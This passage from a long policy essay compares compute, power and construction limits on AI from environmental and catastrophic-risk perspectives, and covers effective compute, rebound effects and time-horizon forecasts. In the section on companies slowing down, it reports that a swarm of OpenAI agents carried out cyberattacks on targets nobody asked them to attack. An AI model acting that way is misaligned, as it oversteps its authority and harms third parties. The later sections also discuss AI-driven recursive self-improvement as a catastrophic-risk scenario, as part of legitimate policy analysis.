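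That is still thousands of times more than a cap on single runs could save directly, so environmental critics have good reason to prefer limits on power or construction. People who fear catastrophe get a slower supply of new chips, but no assurance about what developers will train on the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centers that existed at the end of 2025.

### Moving chips from research to customers

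Other proposals would change how chips are used without limiting buildings or electricity. The most detailed comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes that AI companies shift compute away from capabilities research, defined broadly as training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms and data, and any internal use of AI that helps with either. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share for each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the results.

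Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with example figures for a single company. They did not measure these at a real one.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

On a website with the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) report a fall in capabilities research from 66% to 20%, apparently because they also count customer traffic that the company later uses for training.

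Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and they want governments to use that time to set up a more durable regime, such as the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

For environmental critics almost nothing changes, because the same 93% of chips are in use before and after. If a chip serving customers drew 10% less power than one doing research, total electricity use would fall by about 4%, since 39% of the company's compute in the example moves from research to customers and misuse classifiers. But the company would also have 2.7 times as much compute for serving customers, and it could spend the money it earns from them on more data centers.

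The energy effect depends on whether customers want so much extra computing, which is unknown. Gan studies two extreme cases for when capability research finishes and frees its chips. In the first, customers can use all of the freed compute immediately, and in the second they can use none of it, perhaps because the company built the machines for training and they suit customers poorly, a risk that Anthropic mentions in its registration statement. Gan takes total compute as given, but notes that a company unable to use its freed chips would eventually build less. Environmental critics would therefore gain from reallocation in the second case. Larsen and Dean keep the idle share at 7%, so their example assumes that the second case doesn't happen.

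### When companies slow themselves down

Some companies have begun to talk about slowing down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he came to this view because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

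In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the strongest models. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Neither of his two reasons in September was environmental, and none of the five principles concerns electricity, water or emissions. An environmental critic could support them, but only for other reasons.

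Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

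Delaying a training run only postpones its electricity use. The 29-megawatt site from the earlier example would save at most 29 gigawatt-hours if it stood completely idle for six weeks, and a company short of chips has good reason to use them for something else in the meantime. A month before the delay became public, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also intended to set up its own data centers. A company can pace its training while its electricity use grows rapidly, as Anthropic apparently will.

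The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic should do much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Such a pause could free far more chips than delaying one training run, though the chips' owners could still use them to serve customers.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure for pacing. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit has an advantage over a FLOP ceiling because it also stops a developer whose better algorithms reach the same loss with less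 compute. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss also has no fixed relation to energy use, so two companies could stop at the same loss after using very different amounts of electricity. Both could then run their chips at full power on reinforcement learning.

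### One record for energy and capability

The two groups might both use the information needed to enforce a limit, even if they can't agree on the same one. The European Union's AI Act already covers both subjects, in separate provisions. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can dispute this, but otherwise has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Al Ramiah and colleagues support the European Commission's power to change the threshold without full approval from the European Parliament.

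The energy rule is in Annex XI, which lists the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep. Developers must record a model's "known or estimated energy consumption" and the computing used to train it. The rule also covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but developers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing resources used.

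That last provision treats a count of operations as an adequate substitute for metered electricity, but it is only a partial one, because numerical precision, utilization and cooling all change how much energy the same operations take. The energy item is also in a list about how developers built the model, so it doesn't clearly cover the electricity used later to answer customers' requests. Developers give these documents to regulators on request, but people living beside a gas turbine have no right to read them.

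A log of chip use would be a better common source. The one that Larsen and Dean propose records the type of chip and the hours it worked on each job. Suppose an entry shows 100,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts. With the earlier multiplier of 2.44 for the rest of the facility,

energy = 100,000 hours × 0.7 kW × 2.44 ≈ 171,000 kWh, or 171 megawatt-hours

At 40% utilization, and with the 16-bit speed that Scher and colleagues use, the same entry gives

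operations = 100,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

If the job was further training of an existing model, it would break the proposed limit of 10^23. If it ran on coal power, it would also have emitted about 171 tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming roughly one tonne per megawatt-hour. Both groups can therefore use the same log entry, whether to check the training limit or to estimate emissions.

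To judge the environmental harm, people need to know where the chips were and what powered them. Larsen and Dean don't ask for either, since a capabilities experiment is equally relevant to them whether it runs in Texas or Norway. Reporting the site and its metered electricity would take little extra effort. The meter readings would also be useful to people concerned about catastrophic risk, since Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among the ways to find undeclared chips.

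Company-wide percentages alone would be much less useful to environmental critics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the allocation of the company's compute as one of three public measures of progress. If the company halved the share that goes to research while doubling its total compute, it would do as much research as before and use roughly twice the electricity. Both groups therefore need totals, and environmental critics need them for each site.

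### The proposals compared

The table assumes that companies comply and that restricted work doesn't move elsewhere.

| Proposal | What it limits, and who applies it | Effect on energy use | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compute Pause Button" (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | FLOP per model; governments | Almost none directly, unless they also set quotas on chip production | Prevents larger runs, but needs regular revision as methods improve |
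| Draft international agreement (Scher and colleagues) | FLOP per model and research on algorithms; a coalition led by the United States and China | Small directly, since existing chips keep running; may slow new orders | The tightest restraint here, but weaker if small runs become dangerous |
| Power cap (O'Neill and colleagues) | Total electricity; governments | Stops growth or cuts use, depending on the level | Slows research in general; the largest single runs still fit |
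| Construction moratorium (McKibben) | New data centers; governments | Prevents much of the growth; existing sites keep running | Slows the supply of compute; forbids no model |
| Reallocation (Larsen and Dean) | Share of compute for capabilities research; companies, with auditors | Close to none if customers use the freed chips | Slows research substantially |
| Anthropic's training delay (Amodei) | Start date of one training run; the company itself | Close to none | Postpones one model by at least six weeks |
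| Limits on pretraining loss (Pachocki, as described by Kaplan) | How well a model predicts text before further training; each company | No fixed effect | Holds back pretraining but not reinforcement learning |
| EU AI Act | No ceiling; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP and energy records for general-purpose models | None directly | Requires safety work but permits larger models |

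## When better efficiency cuts energy use and speeds AI progress

All of these limits loosen over time, because chips do more work per joule each year and researchers keep finding training methods that need fewer operations. An environmental critic sees a 12-fold gain in efficiency as a chance to do the same computing with a twelfth of the electricity, while a catastrophic-risk advocate worries that a developer will get 12 times as much out of the same electricity.

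### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, thanks to better methods. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which expresses a training run in terms of what it would have cost with older methods. If methods have improved sixfold since some base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 6 × 10^25 base-year FLOP. Written out in full:

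effective compute = power × time × FLOP per joule × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

The first four terms are the earlier energy formula, rearranged to give the number of operations the chips actually perform. Including algorithmic efficiency gives a measure closer to capability.

A site that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours, or 8.64 × 10^14 joules. If all of that energy goes to one training run, the run performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations at the earlier assumptions of 10^12 FLOP per joule and 40% utilization. With algorithmic efficiency set at 1 for the base year, effective compute is also 3.5 × 10^26.

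If new chips double FLOP per joule and better methods raise algorithmic efficiency sixfold, the effect on energy use and AI progress depends on which quantity the law holds fixed.

| What the law holds fixed | Energy | Operations performed | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvements | 240 GWh | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Power | 240 GWh | 6.9 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^27 (12 times higher) |
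| FLOP | 120 GWh | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 (6 times higher) |
| Effective compute | 20 GWh | 5.8 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 (unchanged) |

A power cap guarantees environmental critics a limit on electricity use, but it lets the developer turn the whole 12-fold gain into a stronger model. Under a FLOP cap, the better chips halve the electricity needed for the same operations, but the sixfold improvement from better methods all goes into capability. Only a cap on effective compute holds capability constant, and it also cuts the run's energy use by 92%.

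That last result makes the cap on effective compute look somewhat better than it is. The run now finishes in a little over eight days, which leaves the site free for the other 92 days. If the operator fills that time with other models or customers' requests, the saving disappears.

The example also combines improvements that take different lengths of time. FLOP per joule on leading chips has been rising 40% a year, which doubles it in about two years, whereas sixfold is a central estimate of the algorithmic gain in one year. One year of both improvements multiplies effective compute per joule by 1.4 × 6, or 8.4. To keep effective compute flat using a power cap alone, a government would have to cut the site from 100 megawatts to 12 after one year, 1.4 after two and 0.17 after three, which are deeper cuts than any environmental critic is asking for.

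Regulators can measure power use and count operations, but they have no direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency. They learn how much a new method improves efficiency only after somebody has trained a model with it and tested the result. A cap on effective compute is therefore a useful benchmark, but nobody could write it as a rule today. Al Ramiah and colleagues try to approximate such a cap with a falling FLOP ceiling, and Scher and colleagues with research restrictions.

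### How fast training methods improve

The figure of six comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks are standard tests for AI models, and most are useful only for a year or two before the best models score near the top. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting this equation to 1,324 scores:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

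C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise around that point. This step doesn't use dates or training compute.

A second equation, C = k × ln(F) + q, relates capability C to training compute F, measured in FLOP. Here k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and q is the quality of the methods (the paper calls it b). To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models within each family of Meta's LLaMA models, where the training recipe is the same and only the compute changes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

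A FLOP cap would not directly limit progress from better methods. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues calculate that with training compute frozen, better methods alone would still add around 0.3 units a year. On that estimate, a cap would slow progress by a little under half. This assumes researchers would keep finding improvements at the same rate without larger runs, which is far from certain.

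The uncertainty is large, and most of it comes from k. Only three LLaMA families, with four models each, had enough data. LLaMA 2 alone implies a gain of 4 times a year, LLaMA 3.1 alone implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A figure of 1 would mean that methods aren't improving and a FLOP cap freezes capability. If the figure were 50, a developer under the same cap could make up for a hundredfold cut in compute in about 14 months. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones, they got a central figure of 9.

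They also assume a better method helps small and large runs equally. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 6-fold to 28-fold as runs became a hundred times larger. If many methods behave like this, a low FLOP cap would hold back more progress than a single yearly rate suggests.

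Some estimates are much higher for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catching up is easier because followers know the capability is achievable and can train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. For each capability level, one informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 fitted a line to the models that had each used less training compute than any before them. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

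A critic objected that outliers drove the result, naming Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reputedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the analyst excluded those models, the median yearly gain stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. A harder objection to answer is that the yearly gain ranged from about 2-fold at one capability level to about 30,000-fold at another, which suggests that the method is fragile. Newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference. The analyst forecast a 20-fold gain, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The critic also thought the older estimate of 3-fold was too low for catch-up.

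These rates determine how soon a given model could be built under a fixed ceiling. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling of Scher and colleagues after about four years at a 3-fold annual gain, two and a half years at 6-fold, and 20 months at 16-fold. The energy needed to build it would also fall to about 1% of the original, even on unchanged chips, which is a large improvement if the model is judged by its electricity use.

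### What Anthropic disclosed about its own models

Kaplan, who has data that outsiders lack, argues that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. His claim goes further than the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so if better methods gave a sixfold gain each year, methods and compute would contribute almost equally.

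Part of the gap may come from inaccurate compute estimates. Faisal (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had long overestimated how much compute went into the largest models. An analyst who relies on such an overestimate credits compute with gains that came from methods. Still, the statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP doesn't cover every model. The strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more, according to a reply in backslashN's forum thread. Kaplan also still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

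Some of the algorithmic gain comes after pretraining. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 score 127, 142.5 and 149. Yet all three have almost the same pretraining loss, Faisal reports. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss and scores only 137, so a cap on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. The difference is largely reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning uses compute too, and reasoning models like o3 think for longer before they answer, so the jump in scores isn't all a free gain from cleverer methods.)

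Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. An official enforcing a cap on effective compute would have had to choose which trend to rely on.

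Anthropic has responded by lowering the threshold it recommends for regulation. It had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in California, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that the higher threshold could miss capable models, and that progress may speed up without larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. Like a cap, a fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, and Kaplan proposes measuring both.

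### More work from each chip

Running AI models is becoming more efficient, as is training them. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But the amount of work that AI agents can do on the world's chips has grown faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models, and found that capacity for agents rose 4.6-fold over the year, while compute capacity counted in 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold.

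The gap arises largely because newer chips suit agents better. A model writes its answers piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory for each piece, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. A limit on FLOP per second doesn't account for faster memory, so two chips with the same FLOP rating can support quite different numbers of agents.

A rough calculation shows what happened to electricity in the meantime. If the average chip became 40% more efficient over the year, then 2.6 times as much compute capacity needed about 2.6 / 1.4, or 1.9 times, as much power. Each watt supported around two and a half times as much agent work as before, and the total power requirement still nearly doubled. (The 40% is the rate for leading chips, and older chips stay in use, so the true rise in power may have been larger.)

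### The rebound effect

The economist William Stanley Jevons described this pattern in *The Coal Question* in 1865. Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power worth using in many more places, and Britain burned more coal. Economists speak of the Jevons paradox when the rebound effect is large enough to cancel the whole saving. They measure the rebound as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

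Suppose engineers halve the energy each query takes. If people send the same number of queries, energy use falls by 50%, as expected. If cheaper queries lead people to send 50% more, energy use falls by only 25%, and the rebound is 50%. If people send three times as many, energy use rises by 50%, and the rebound is 200%.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply the idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They reject the assumption that better technical efficiency will by itself reduce environmental harm. Total harm also depends on business incentives, government policy and social habits, so they want researchers to combine studies of a system's whole life cycle with studies of the economy around it. They include indirect effects, such as AI making another product cheaper so that people buy more of it. They explain how a rebound can happen but don't establish how large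 it is in AI.

AI executives have described the same mechanism as good news. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model it had trained cheaply, and investors worried that demand for chips would fall. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use of AI would soar.

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. Yet Google's environmental report for 2024 shows that its data centers used about 30.8 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, 27% more than in 2023 and more than double the figure for 2020. The number of Gemini prompts would have had to grow 33-fold within a year to keep their total electricity use level.

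These figures show that efficiency didn't prevent growth, but they don't prove a rebound, which is only the extra use that efficiency causes. Google's data centers also train models, run YouTube and rent computing to other companies, and much of that growth might have happened without the efficiency gains. The figure for the median prompt also doesn't cover video generation or an agent that works for hours, either of which can use far more energy than a short text answer.

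Prices are better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. Yet spending has risen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. When buyers spend more on something as its price falls, the quantity they use must have grown by a larger factor than the price has fallen. But better models also attract customers, so some of that growth would have happened at the old prices.

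When computing is scarce, the rebound can cancel nearly all the energy savings in the short run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts a shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for agents, which have to keep a lot of text in memory. In a shortage, every running chip already has a queue of work, so a method that halves the computing per request lets the operator serve twice as many requests with the same electricity. Efficiency then affects energy use mainly through decisions about building new data centers, because it could make them less necessary or more profitable.

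Efficiency gains have nearly offset growing demand for computing before. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that the world's data centers used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown by 550%. But much of the improvement came from moving work out of small, half-idle server rooms into large, well-run sites, and a company can make that move only once. The pattern has not held for AI. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025, even though efficiency was improving rapidly.

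### From Green AI to absolute limits

Early environmental critics of AI asked for research into efficiency, which some catastrophic-risk advocates now want to restrict. In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, which estimated the carbon emissions from training several language models. Its most famous estimate was for an automated search for a better model design, which it put at about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), mostly at Google, later calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that this estimate was about 88 times too high. Strubell and colleagues' recommendations didn't depend on the estimate. They wanted researchers to report training time, have fairer access to computing, and prioritize efficient hardware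 and algorithms.

*Green AI*, by Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, appeared the same year and gave the movement its name. It criticized "Red AI", research that uses massive computing to improve accuracy, and noted that the compute behind prominent results had grown 300,000-fold in six years. The paper described the computing needed to produce a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computing needed to process one example, D is the size of the training data and H is the number of experiments needed to tune the model. Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report how much computing they used and reviewers to treat efficiency as an achievement alongside accuracy. They thought Red AI produced valuable results and did not want to prohibit it.

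*Green AI* recommended measuring the computation a method requires by its number of floating-point operations. It argued that this count allows a fair comparison between methods, whereas electricity use depends on the hardware and carbon emissions depend on the local grid. Advocates of limiting AI computing to reduce catastrophic risk later settled on the same unit for similar reasons. *Green AI* treats a low count as a success, but for someone enforcing a cap on training computation, a strong model with a low count is a warning that the cap has stopped working.

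Schwartz and colleagues also hoped that efficient methods would let a student with a laptop do first-rate research. People who want inspectors to find every dangerous training run would see that as a serious problem.

Over the next several years, the emphasis moved from efficiency toward limits. In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether developers should build ever-larger models at all. By 2025, Strubell, who had recommended efficient algorithms in 2019, was warning with two co-authors that efficiency could increase consumption. In 2026, O'Neill and colleagues proposed electricity budgets, and McKibben called for a moratorium. Companies had meanwhile delivered much of the efficiency recommended in the early papers, but total electricity use had still risen.

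This shift brings environmental critics closer to catastrophic-risk advocates, since both now talk about limits. It also makes environmental critics less dependent on algorithmic research. Someone who believes that efficiency will solve the energy problem has to defend that research against restriction, but a binding power cap would limit the industry's electricity use regardless of efficiency. Efficiency would then determine how much useful computing society gets within the cap, and so perhaps how willing people are to tolerate it.

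### Should environmental critics welcome efficiency research?

The answer depends on which part of the effective-compute formula the research improves.

Better cooling and power supply raise the FLOP per joule of a whole facility, but even perfect equipment would let a site do at most about 1.4 times as much computing on the same power. A catastrophic-risk advocate can accept this increase because better training methods produce an equal one in about ten weeks at the sixfold annual rate. New clean power is even easier to accept because it reduces emissions without changing effective compute, unless the extra supply lets companies build more.

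Using smaller models for simple jobs can also save a lot of energy. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) compared single-task models with general-purpose ones on the same tasks and found that the general-purpose models could use orders of magnitude more energy. A company that sends recipe translations to a small specialized model saves electricity without improving its most capable model, though it may give the freed chips to its researchers.

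The two groups conflict over research on training methods. A method that cuts the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of six could save five sixths of a run's energy. It could also let a developer train a far more capable model, or let someone with a sixth of the chips train a dangerous one. Efficient inference, which lowers the cost of serving customers, raises a similar problem. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate and test huge numbers of answers, so more efficient inference reduces the computing needed for that stage of training. It also lets a company run more agents on its own research.

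Catastrophic-risk advocates disagree about whether to restrict these methods. Scher and colleagues want to, while a proposal known as Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. An environmental critic would find it easier to support Plan A, since every operator could adopt the most efficient methods. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure undermines the reasoning behind Plan A, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to exploit such advances. Someone replying in the same thread is less alarmed, guessing that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have cut the compute needed to a third. If so, matching that model would still take 10^26 FLOP, too much for a small hidden cluster.

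Restricting research on methods could also harm the environment. In the worked example, the new chips alone reduce the energy needed for a given effective compute from 240 gigawatt-hours to 120, and the new methods reduce it to 20. If a government blocked the methods but set no power cap, a developer determined to reach that level of compute would use six times as much electricity as it would with them. Developers might give up instead, since each advance would cost more. But a company racing its competitors, with investors willing to pay, could order more chips.

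An environmental critic therefore has good reason to oppose a restriction on training methods on its own, but much less reason if it comes with a firm power cap. Someone concerned about catastrophic risk has a similar objection to a power cap on its own, because without a restriction on methods, effective compute can still grow about eightfold a year on the central estimates. Each could support the other's measure as half of a package, but the argument was originally attractive because a single limit was supposed to address both concerns, and the package requires two.

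## How far less computing would slow dangerous capabilities

Someone who fears a catastrophe would judge these limits by how much more time they allow for testing models, preparing defenses or negotiating an agreement. Published estimates of the delay from having less computing range from five hours to seven years. Much of that range comes from differences in the size of the cut being considered, and the rest from disagreement about whether researchers need ever more computing to keep finding better methods.

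### A model of compute and task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive the longest of these delays in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, where Becker works. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon on software tasks doubled every seven months, while the compute used for research and training also grew exponentially.

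Their model has two parts. The horizon depends only on effective compute, with algorithmic efficiency written as A. And A improves through experiments, which take compute of their own:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If E stays flat, each improvement makes the next one harder, and progress in methods slows down. A company that wants methods to keep improving at the same percentage rate has to keep increasing E. After an adjustment period of some months, the quantities grow in step:

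growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the methods stay the same. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. (A company whose compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold has halved its growth rate in this sense.)

Ho and colleagues expected a freeze on training compute to slow progress by a little under half, but they assumed that methods would keep improving at the same rate. Under the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress would keep slowing toward zero if the freeze also covered experiments.

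To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, much as Ho and colleagues had done. Their model predicts that horizon plotted against compute forms a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after adjusting for the amount of data used to train each AI model. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because it rests on two families and the lines flatten somewhat at the top.

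One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models can then do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach the same milestone seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. No government imposes the slowdown in this scenario, so it shows only what slower growth might do, whatever the cause.

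### Faster progress than the model assumed

The pace has roughly doubled since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, up from a little over threefold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

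Training compute for frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year, and that growth hasn't sped up to match the new pace of horizon growth. The ratio between horizon growth and compute growth, which Whitfill and colleagues assume is constant, therefore seems to have changed. One explanation is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that several measures of capability accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. METR's November figures don't show that slowdown yet.

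Faster progress shrinks the delay that a given slowdown buys:

delay = doublings still to go × doubling time × (1/f − 1)

where f is the fraction of the old growth rate that remains. The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, so a working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away. If growth halves today, the delay is about 18 months with the old doubling time and about nine with the new one. Without any slowdown, the new trend reaches the working month around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection even begins.

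Benchmark tasks may be a poor guide to real work, though. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months on the new trend. The gap may take longer to close, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

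### Can researchers replace experiments?

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues treat compute for experiments as the only input that limits progress in methods, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. In an appendix, they add human research labor as a second input. Compute and capability then grow in proportion only if labor slows along with compute, and a company with capable AI agents could keep adding labor.

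AI labor already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how large this effect is at the company. As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI labor probably explained most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if each speedup leads to the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were also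 unsure how to interpret that evidence.

Limits on computing would slow dangerous capabilities less if labor can easily substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats easy substitution as one of two necessary conditions for an intelligence explosion. Better researchers might choose and design experiments well enough to need fewer of them. But if research needs labor and compute in nearly fixed proportions, adding researchers without adding compute would achieve little.

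*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-only takeoff is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier, or researchers may learn to extrapolate from them more reliably.

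Chan and colleagues also estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's current compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. A 90% cut would still leave hundreds of thousands, far more than the thousands of human researchers such companies employ. The same cut would leave a tenth of the compute for experiments, so a limit would slow progress mainly by restricting experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three activities that a shortage of compute could slow: experiments, inference for AI researchers, and training. A power cap tight enough to create a shortage would restrict all three, while a ceiling on the size of single runs would restrict experiments only when they are large.

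### What it takes to find a better method, and to benefit from it

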